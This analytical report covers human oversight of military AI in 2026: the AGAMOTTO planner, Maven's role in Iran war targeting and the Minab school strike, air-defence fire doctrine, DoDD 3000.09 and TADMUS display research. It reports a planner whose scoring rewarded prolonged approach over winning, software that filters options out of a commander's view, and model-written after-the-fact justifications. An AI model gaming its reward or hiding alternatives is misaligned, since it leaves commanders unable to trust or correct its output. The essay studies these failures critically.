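Some planning software is still slow and unsuccessful. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point is developing AGAMOTTO, a prototype that would let the leader of a small unit test a plan in simulation or ask for a new one. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) tested the prototype on a fight between two squads of about ten soldiers in a digital copy of a training village in California. It could replay a leader's planned route, but its simulated soldiers could not scout ahead or take cover in buildings.

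AGAMOTTO generated its own plans using reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and receives points for good results. Corbett tested five versions on a desktop computer. They took between 2.6 and 3.8 hours, within the six-hour limit he had set, but none found a winning plan. Four of the five, including the one with the highest average score, killed no enemy soldiers.

Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre approach. The scoring may also have contributed, because destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, while each decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002. A run could last 5,000 steps, so a squad might earn more by approaching the enemy for a long time than by destroying it. A commander would have good reason to reject such a plan even if it scored well.

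Corbett proposes having the software start from the leader's own plan and improve it, an approach he has not yet tested. This could save hours, but it might keep the software close to the leader's existing ideas. A leader who wants a second opinion may need a plan with a different starting point.

Other developers promise much faster results. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reports on a tool that uses software agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Tucker also notes continuing concerns about the agents' power and governance. The tool aims to produce options within seconds, but the commander still needs time to compare them. In DASH-2, some tools produced about 300 solutions for each problem, which would take two and a half hours to read at 30 seconds each.

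### The triage trap

No commander can read 300 plans in a crisis, so a person or software has to choose which ones to display. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this choice can settle the decision before the commander knows there is one to make. He describes software that highlights a single "best" target and filters out the rest, so the commander can only approve or refuse it.

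Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software prefers, whereas in the triage trap the commander never sees the alternatives. The distinction is less sharp if automation bias includes errors of omission. But Talbert is right that the usual remedy would not work, because telling a commander to be more sceptical of the highlighted building doesn't reveal the other buildings.

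Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must display alternative targets, competing explanations or the uncertainty of its output, even if this takes longer. Talbert makes an exception for missile defence and attacks by drone swarms, where the machine may have to act faster than people can. The proposal applies mainly to planned strikes, where a mistake may be irreversible and the commander can often wait.

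The evidence for the trap is mostly anecdotal and does not establish how often a good option disappears. In a training exercise that Talbert took part in, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to footage of a disguised role-player leaving by a side exit. An analyst later found the person by rewinding the footage. The exercise shows that software can hide something important, but people can recover it if they keep access to the original material and have a reason to look. Talbert also mentions contested reports that operators of Israel's Lavender targeting system spent little time on each proposed target.

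Ohlund argues the opposite, that software widens the choice. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance or protection against air defences. Software can work through far more of these combinations than a staff can. People also leave out most possible plans, as the operators in DASH-2 presumably did when they produced three in 16 minutes, and their commander gets no list of the plans they overlooked. A fair test would therefore compare the plans a commander sees with and without the software.

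The DASH trials don't settle the question, because counting plans does not measure how different they are. Three hundred plans could be one attack with 300 slightly different timings. The published accounts also omit how many plans reached the commander, who could have seen fewer options even if the software searched more widely.

How the display selects plans may matter more than how many the software generates. In the example of the launcher beside a village, a display of the two highest-scoring plans would still omit the option of waiting if the penalty were 1. Showing the highest-scoring plan at each of several penalties would be more useful. The commander would then see three real alternatives and their trade-offs, rather than ten versions of the missile strike.

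### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American side used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries a Washington Post report, describes how Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

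Maven also recommends which unit should attack a target and with what weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that commanders can now identify a target, choose a course of action and order the strike in one system, instead of consulting eight or nine. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day.

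Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. Whether it is enough depends largely on what people do before they approve a target.

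If each target took an analyst two hours to check carefully, 85 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check 340 targets a day. Because a building does not move, a lack of time to review it as a target usually comes from the pace that commanders have chosen and the number of analysts they have assigned.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that at least 175 people died, many of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

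The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that the Pentagon intended to withhold the results until after the November elections. Much of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials, who have told reporters that the preliminary findings pointed to an American strike. As of September, the United States had not officially accepted responsibility.

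The evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but satellite images show a wall between them from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website. The Washington Post's sources agreed that the building was on an American target list but gave different accounts of why. One said analysts had identified it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area.

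At least one American analyst had noticed the changes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays American press coverage, says that the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. The analyst had therefore contradicted the target list nearly seven years before the strike, but apparently where the people choosing targets would not see it. The doubts aboard the USS Sides in 1988 similarly did not reach the people making the decision.

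Less is certain about the human review. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who believe that the compound came from a list the United States had built over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If those reviewers had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established publicly whether they did. These sources mostly describe normal practice, and three people told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again in such a large and fast campaign.

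Central Command may also have had fewer people to catch the mistake. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) says that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. Whether a larger team would have examined this building is unknown.

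The role of AI is the most disputed part. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. According to a New York Times report quoted by Klare, officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Both accounts could be true if Maven took the building from an old human-made list and recommended it again, repeating a mistake that people had made. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

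American officials also allege that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If the officials are right, those staff made an error of omission by skipping a check they thought the software was doing. Six weeks before the strike, Talbert had warned that "The AI already checked that" was one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

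The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the allegation about Maven, because a person can make the final decision while wrongly believing that a check took place.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Software could have done both, but someone had to direct it to check that building. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI selects worse targets than people do. It is not a clear case of the triage trap either, because the list included a false target rather than omitting a better option, and the reviewers lacked the evidence against that target.

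Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI check might well detect a new wall or a football pitch, but it could find a note like the one from 2019 only if it had access to the system that held the note. Staff would also need to know which targets the AI had examined.

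## Doctrine and authority: settling disagreements before they happen

A crew with 13 seconds to decide has no time to work out who has final authority. Commanders can settle that beforehand by writing down who may fire, who may stop a shot, what happens if nobody answers, and which targets the software may engage by itself. Armed forces call such standing guidance "doctrine".

### Who may fire, who may stop, and what silence means

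There is a good reason to let more people stop a shot than start one. In the earlier examples, an officer's judgement was reliable enough to block some of the system's shots but not nearly reliable enough to justify firing against its advice. In the Gettysburg shootdown, a staff lawyer noticed the blue symbol, but a different person gave the orders to stop and did not give one for almost five minutes. A rule that let anyone who saw a friendly symbol call "hold fire" would have let the lawyer make the call without going through that person.

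But every extra person with a veto may also stop a shot at a real missile. If ten people each independently stop 2% of such shots by mistake, together they would stop about 18%. Two people would stop about 4%. A commander might therefore let anyone stop a shot at an aircraft, but let only one or two people stop a shot at a missile.

Doctrine also has to cover what a battery does when it asks for permission to fire and gets no answer because headquarters is busy or the radio has failed. If silence means "no", as it did for Patriot crews after the second shootdown of 2003, friendly jets are safer, but a ballistic missile may land while the crew waits. If it means "yes", the crew can fire at the missile sooner but is more likely to shoot down a friendly jet.

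Rules for automatic fire are safer if they depend on what the radar measures as well as on the software's label. The Army later banned automatic fire at aircraft, but the ban does not protect an aircraft that the software labels as a missile. If automatic fire also required a speed of at least 800 metres per second, which hardly any jet can reach, the descending Tornado could not have qualified, whatever its label. But a person would then have to approve fire at slower anti-radiation missiles, and some might hit the battery while the crew hesitated. A minimum speed might not have saved the F/A-18 pilot, because interference can create a false track that moves as fast as a missile. To guard against false tracks, the rule would need to require confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as a satellite that detects launches.

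### A decision table for three targets

The table below illustrates one possible set of defaults, not any service's actual orders. The harm ratios are invented, and the thresholds are calculated from them with the formula used earlier.

| | Ballistic missile | Sea-skimming missile | Unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a missed threat compared with a wrong shot | 50 to 1, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft | 5 to 1 | 1 to 2, because it may be an airliner |
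| Threshold for firing | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| Who starts the shot | The software, if a second sensor agrees | A person at long range, the software at close range | A named officer |
| Who may stop it | The officer in charge of the battery | The captain or the air-defence officer | Anyone with contrary evidence |
| The system says "hostile" and the crew doubts it | Fire | Fire in wartime, unless the crew knows of a friendly aircraft there | Hold fire and look for more evidence |
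| The crew says "hostile" and the system does not | Hold fire, unless a launch warning supports the crew | Hold fire, unless a lookout or another ship confirms it | Hold fire |
| Nobody answers | Fire | Fire at close range | Hold fire |
| Error that the default accepts | Interceptors wasted on false tracks, and the loss of any friendly aircraft that strays into the area | The loss of a friendly helicopter flying low without IFF | An attacker may get the first shot |

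In the earlier examples, a track that the system flagged and the officer judged friendly had a 14% or 47% chance of being hostile, depending on the base rate. Both figures are above the threshold for the ballistic missile and below the threshold for the unidentified aircraft, so those two defaults remain correct even if the commander misjudges the base rate.

The sea-skimming missile is different because its threshold lies between the two figures. Firing is the better default during a missile campaign but not on a quiet patrol, so someone has to be responsible for changing the default when the threat changes.

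The ballistic-missile default also depends on keeping friendly aircraft out of the area. If jets fly home through it, a wrong shot may kill an aircrew. If that makes a wrong shot 20 times as harmful, the threshold for firing rises from 2% to about 29%, and at the lower base rate the firing crew should hold fire. Closing the airspace can therefore do as much to justify automatic fire as improving the software.

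Holding fire on an unidentified aircraft is less dangerous than it may appear. If the aircraft launches a missile, that missile is a new track with its own default, and the ship can still try to shoot it down. The argument is weaker when the missile would arrive too fast for the ship to stop, or when the aircraft itself is the weapon, as the captain of the Vincennes worried it might be.

### The Navy's preference and the Army's

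The Navy leaned towards human judgement with Aegis, while the Army leaned towards automatic operation with Patriot. Kahn and colleagues find evidence of the Navy's preference in its staffing as well as its manuals. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the 1991 Navy manual that warned crews about faulty IFF also told them to train until their actions became "almost second nature", which is close to the drilling that investigators criticised in the Army. Doctrine that favours human judgement also does not necessarily favour holding fire, since people can be quicker to shoot than the software, as the Vincennes crew was.

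A rough calculation shows why neither preference is right everywhere. Suppose that crews in approval mode run out of time on 5% of real missiles and approve shots at 20% of false alarms. In veto mode, crews stop 1% of shots at real missiles and allow 60% of shots at false alarms. Suppose again that a missed missile does five times the harm of a wrong shot.

| | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
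| Heavy attack: 100 missiles, 5 false alarms | 5 missed, 1 wrong shot (harm 26) | 1 missed, 3 wrong shots (harm 8) |
| Light attack: 10 missiles, 100 false alarms | 0.5 missed, 20 wrong shots (harm 22.5) | 0.1 missed, 60 wrong shots (harm 60.5) |

The Army had prepared for conditions like those in the first row, but in Iraq it met conditions like those in the second. The Navy's approach would have suited Iraq better, but it would leave a ship more exposed in a mass attack.

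The casualties don't show which service was wiser. Aegis crews killed 290 people in 1988 and Patriot batteries killed three in 2003, but one airliner accounts for the whole difference, and nobody has published how often either approach prevented a mistake. The Army kept its default after the conditions that justified it no longer held. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations should review such policies whenever the equipment or its use changes.

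### Shared doctrine between crew and software

A crew and its software can disagree simply because they apply different rules. If the crew's orders require two signs of hostility and the software needs only one, the display will keep marking tracks as hostile when the crew is not allowed to attack them. The crew may then learn to ignore the label, even when it is right.

Commanders can prevent these disagreements by using one set of written criteria for both the crew's orders and the software's settings. Before a deployment, it helps to run ordinary cases through both, such as an airliner that takes off late or a damaged jet returning without IFF. Where the answers differ, someone can decide which is correct while there is still time to discuss it.

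But if the crew and the software apply identical criteria and those criteria are wrong, both will make the same mistake. It is safer for them to share the rule about what justifies a shot while using different evidence to judge whether the track meets it.

### Shared doctrine between allies

Allied forces need common procedures too. Their aircraft and batteries must load the same IFF codes and change them at the same time. They need the same map of return routes, the same definition of "hostile", and notice when a commander changes the weapons control status. They also need a radio channel that an ally can use to stop a shot.

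In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwait shot down three American F-15E fighters. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describes the incident as friendly fire and reports that, about a month later, a surface-to-air missile hit a jet flown by one of the same pilots over Iran.

Friendly fire alone does not show which procedure failed or whether software misidentified the jets, so the incident is not evidence about AI. However, because three jets were involved, a single cause, such as a wrong code, a message that never arrived, or one mistaken belief about who was flying there, is more likely than three separate failures. If each jet's IFF failed 2% of the time, independently of the others, all three would fail together only 8 times in a million.

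One ally can shoot down another's aircraft even when both are following orders. For example, American jets might switch to a new return route at 03:00 while the host country's battery still has the old one. The battery's commander has declared the airspace along the new route "weapons free" because no friendly aircraft should be there. The battery's software treats the jets' position as evidence that they are hostile, and the crew checks the same outdated order and agrees. A call to the air base might reveal the error, which a more sceptical crew or a better classifier could still miss.

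### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. That includes weapons in veto mode. In a semi-autonomous weapon, which corresponds to approval mode, an operator selects the targets.

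Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person may exercise this judgement earlier, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not manually control every shot. The policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The Department of Defense also exempts some weapons from it, including supervised systems, such as automatic missile defences, that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

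That exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. An earlier Department of Defense version explicitly excluded humans as targets. Neither wording makes clear how to treat a crewed aircraft. The distinction also works only if the software classifies the target correctly.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's general standards for testing, training and displays. A display must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take automatically. The Patriot battalion's tactical director needed that information in 2003 before ordering the launchers to ready. The directive also allows for some mistakes, because it defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels and expressly excludes never engaging a target from that definition.

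Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well the review works, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The rules are under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

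*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a larger change. The directive would cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. This would close a gap, because a program that gives a person a list of targets can shape the decision as strongly as the weapon does. The proposed definition still covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human action, so it would exclude a tool that waits for an officer's approval. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill goes further on this point, since it would extend limits on autonomy to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

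*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that tries to make "appropriate" human judgement more specific. Systems would have to let people intervene or stop them, give their supervisors enough data, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. These records could show how often crews overrule a system and how often they are right, which nobody outside the services can currently tell. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

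### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is planning for its own territory, would make these rules harder to apply. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that could hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. Software would have to detect the launch, predict the missile's path and choose an interceptor in that time. Planners would be strongly tempted to use AI for all of this and to let it fire unless someone objected.

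The directive's exemption covers "local" defence, including networks in which the weapon is not at the base it protects. A shield over a continent is not obviously local, so the Pentagon might have to put an automatic version through senior review or change the directive's wording.

In peacetime, almost every large rocket launched is carrying a satellite or being tested. An automatic shot at one of them over Russia or China could start the war that the shield was meant to deter. Waiting for a person's approval would be safer on an ordinary day, but it could use up the only minutes in which an orbital interceptor would work. A sensible default might be to hold fire during this early phase and rely on interceptors that can act later, unless political leaders had already declared an attack likely. That would give up part of the orbital weapons' appeal.

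### International texts

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and 58 states supported it by November 2024. It is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias, but each state decides how.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could produce something stronger, but they work by consensus, which makes progress difficult. States have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries have called for a ban, which the United States does not support.

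Governments also disagree about the wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education website, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. "Control" suggests that someone can affect the particular shot, while a commander can exercise "judgment" weeks earlier by setting the rules. Giving someone three seconds to veto a shot might satisfy either phrase on paper, so a treaty using either would still need to specify what that person must know and be able to do.

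### Certification before purchase

ARI wants Congress to require military AI to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A developer would have to show, among other things, that its system is robust, that people can oversee it, and that it can explain its output. A standard document would list the system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses.

ARI's best argument is that by the time a crew receives a system, its designers have already decided what the display shows and how long the operator has to object. By then, the programme also has supporters who will resist expensive changes. Patriot's history fits this argument, since users tested it too late to alter the basic design.

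The argument against caution is that delay can also kill people. Drones change quickly, and a battery without a new defence may be worse off than one with an imperfect defence. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. CSIS argues that prolonged caution has its own drawbacks, because Russia is learning from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. It recommends gaining experience in exercises, where mistakes do less damage.

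A certificate could also mislead its readers if the tests used a different mix of traffic from what the crew would meet. Retraining the software could make the tests out of date. Finding a fault also does not ensure that anyone fixes it. The Army's own tests, for example, had revealed Patriot's misclassifications before 2003.

Testing in two stages would address much of both sides' concern. A short check before purchase would look for faults that would be expensive to repair later, and a full test would follow before the system goes to a crew. The full test would need repeating when the software, the theatre or the typical traffic changed. Existing law may provide some of the groundwork. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and guidelines for buying new ones.

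### Meaningful human command

Some proposals would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The most important person would then be the commander who decides where the system may operate, what it may attack and when it must stop, rather than the operator who approves each shot. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related case for abandoning talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop, because the phrase wrongly implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. It argues that policy should instead emphasise the accountable human judgement behind authorising force.

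In missile defence, an operator who has two seconds to veto a shot contributes little, while the commander who wrote the firing rule had days to consider base rates, friendly traffic and the harm of each mistake. Requiring last-second approval could become a formality that lets missiles through and catches few errors.

The risk is that a commander's role could shrink to signing a general order. A commander cannot foresee every aircraft with a broken transponder, and the crew may know something during an engagement that nobody knew when the rule was written. The Patriot batteries in 2003 had commanders, criteria and rules of engagement, but none of these stopped the software from firing at a false track.

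A commander who understands a system well enough to authorise it should be able to say beforehand what it will do in some awkward cases, and to change its settings within hours when conditions change. A commander who can do neither does not understand what they have authorised. Even a commander who can do both has good reason to keep requiring a person's approval to engage unidentified aircraft, because the crew often has time to learn something new in those cases.

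### Who answers for the decision

The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the June memorandum keeps accountability for AI within the chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. Neither following nor overruling the software's advice is therefore a defence in itself.

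An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. What counts as reasonable depends on what the person knew, what they could have checked and how long they had. A commander may be more to blame than the operator if they set a reckless default or knew of a fault and did not pass on the warning. Developers are harder to hold responsible. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, and an American appeals court rejected their claims.

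Blame can distort an officer's decision if one kind of mistake is more dangerous to their career than another. Suppose an officer expects four times as much punishment for wrongly overruling the system as for wrongly following it. To protect themselves, they should overrule it only when they are more than 80% sure it is wrong. If the two mistakes do equal harm to other people, the right threshold is 50%. Between 50% and 80%, the officer has a personal reason to follow advice they believe is probably wrong.

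Officers may hold fire too long and let a missile through if only friendly fire ends careers, but they may shoot too readily if inquiries punish anyone who fails to defend the ship. When an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the Navy reprimanded the captain, who had not fired. A year later, it disciplined nobody after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. The circumstances differed, and this does not establish that fear of punishment influenced the Vincennes, but other captains could easily have concluded that shooting was safer for them.

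Commanders can reduce the distortion by judging both choices on whether they were reasonable given the evidence the officer had or should have checked. If an officer follows a default under the conditions it was written for, blame for the default itself should fall on whoever approved it, not the officer. An officer who departs from the default should be able to give a reason, which can be as short as "climbing" or "friendly helicopter due", and an inquiry should check that reason against the recorded data. This works only if the recorders are running, which they were not in White's battalion in 2003.

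## Displays and training that help crews handle disagreement

The US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. The programme studied how officers near a hostile coast judge ambiguous aircraft, then built displays and training to help them.

The researchers first put experienced officers through simulated scenarios with the Navy's existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and confused climbing aircraft with descending ones. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of later information. Other experienced crews could evidently make the Vincennes crew's mistake about the airliner's height.

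### The TADMUS display

The prototype display was for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting under the captain. One panel plotted the selected track's height and distance over time, so an officer could see it climbing without remembering its previous height. Another listed the crew's planned responses, such as warnings, with the range at which each would be useful.

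The "Basis for Assessment" panel was the most relevant to disagreements. It showed the software's assessment of a track, the evidence for and against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The officer could then see how the same facts fitted a different explanation. For Flight 655, the panel might have listed the aircraft's course towards the ship as evidence of a threat, its steady climb as evidence against one, and the assumption that a fighter would choose to attack while climbing.

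Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain this design in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* by contrasting command displays, which tell people what to do, with status displays, which show what is known about the situation. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work backwards to find the reasons. Officers who tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire.

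Eight expert Navy teams tested the prototype in four scenarios each, two with the new display beside their usual equipment and two without it. Morrison and colleagues found that teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical tracks early on and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. The advantage in spotting critical tracks disappeared by the end of the scenarios, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Team members also spent less time asking each other for sensor data when they had the display.

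These results are good evidence that the display helped crews notice and respond to real threats, but much weaker evidence that it prevents mistaken shots, which the experiment did not measure directly. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but they looked at the quicker, more graphical panels more often. The researchers did not test the panels separately, so the evidence panel's contribution is unknown.

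Officers disliked one panel, which compared a track with the typical profile of a threat, and did not use it as intended, so the researchers dropped it from the next version. The panel should have suited them well, since matching features to past experience accounted for 87% of how they assessed a situation.

### The crystal ball and the final experiment

TADMUS researchers also trained officers to look for weaknesses in their own conclusions. *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* describes an exercise in which the instructor picks a conclusion, such as "this track is hostile", and tells the officers that an infallible crystal ball shows it is wrong. The officers have to explain how the conclusion could be wrong even though the observations are true. The instructor then says the crystal ball has ruled out that explanation too, and asks for another. Each explanation exposes an assumption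 that a crew may be able to check.

Crews can also use the exercise to test a doubtful conclusion by working out what would have to be true for it to be right. An air-defence officer on an Aegis cruiser once did this with a low, slow aircraft approaching from the direction of Iran and not answering IFF. Everything except its speed suggested an attack, so he considered how a hostile pilot could be targeting the ship. The aircraft was flying straight, which made a search by eye unlikely. It was not heading directly for the ship, so it was also unlikely that someone ashore had given the pilot the ship's position. Nor was it using radar. The only explanation left was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which the officer found implausible. He delayed firing and warned the aircraft by pointing a fire-control radar at it. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which gave a friendly reply.

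*Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* (1998) reports two tests of the training. In the first, 40 Navy officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. The second tested 35 officers from several services before and after two sessions of two hours each, and had no control group.

| | First study: control group | First study: trained group | Second study: before | Second study: after |
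|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found at each pause | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Agreement with an expert's assessment, in one of two scenarios | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

The second row makes the training look more effective than it was, because agreement with the expert did not change in the other scenario of either study. The tests also differed from an engagement because the scenario stopped while officers answered questions, including a direct request for conflicting evidence. Officers evidently learned to produce counter-arguments when asked, but they might not do so unprompted with a missile approaching.

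The training did not make officers less confident in their final assessments, a reasonable concern when teaching people to doubt themselves. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports the same result for Army officers.

The final TADMUS experiment combined the display with training. It involved 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002, *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*). In eight teams, the two senior officers had the new display, and all six members took two and a half hours of decision training and a course on teamwork and debriefing. The other eight teams had the usual equipment and training. Random assignment was not possible, so the groups may have differed from the start.

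A rater who did not know which teams had received the training gave the trained teams higher scores for exchanging information, communicating, and showing initiative and leadership. The improvement in "supporting behavior", probably the category closest to catching a colleague's mistake, was not statistically clear.

Johnston and colleagues also calculated an efficiency score, which rises with a team's performance and falls with the workload its members report. The advantage of the display and training was greatest for actions that were correct but late, and there was little difference for actions taken on time. The researchers take this to mean that the trained teams worked more deliberately without extra strain. Working deliberately is useful when an aircraft may be an airliner, but a crew with 13 seconds to decide may lose the ship if it takes the correct action too late. The statistical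 evidence for this difference between late and on-time actions is also fairly weak.

All six officers had trained, but the gain in efficiency appeared only among the two who had the display. This suggests that the display did more than the training to improve efficiency. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no team had one without the other.

### Showing the reasons behind a recommendation

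Showing the reason for a label can settle a disagreement at once, and a short line such as "no IFF reply, descending" takes only a second or two to read. A full list of evidence and assumptions might take ten seconds, so it is better suited to a track the crew has been following for minutes than to one that has just appeared.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared status displays, which show the situation, with command displays, which give an instruction. In the experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice could form on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had a command display. Status displays therefore seem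 to reduce the harm from wrong information but not eliminate it.

An explanation that would look just as convincing when the system is wrong increases misplaced trust. Suppose software can offer a plausible list of reasons for 95% of its correct "hostile" labels and 90% of its incorrect ones. Seeing the list should therefore multiply the odds of hostility by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the officer treats it as doubling the odds, a disputed track with a 14% chance of being hostile will seem to have a 24% chance. That exceeds the 16.7% threshold from the earlier examples, so the officer would fire when holding fire was better.

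This is most likely when the reasons come from the same faulty sensor as the label, or when a language model writes them to justify an answer it has already given. A list that includes evidence against the label is safer, as long as the software looks for such evidence.

### Warning about unreliable equipment

An officer cannot judge from a system's average accuracy whether to trust it at a given moment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that continually updated a system's confidence in its own ability. The system, a neural network, helped pilots detect and handle icing. Fifteen instructor pilots knew only its overall reliability, while another 15 saw the updated confidence. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches, and those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing.

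The volunteers in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, by contrast, seem to have ignored the number beside each of the aid's answers. The pilots may have benefited because they were professionals and had time to adjust during an approach, whereas the volunteers made a single quick choice. An air-defence crew could resemble either group, depending on how much time it has.

A useful reliability display for such a crew might read: "Of the last 40 tracks flagged in this area, 38 were friendly." This takes about two seconds to read and shows the crew the base rate. But the figure requires someone to find out afterwards what those 40 tracks were, and it can become outdated as soon as the enemy attacks.

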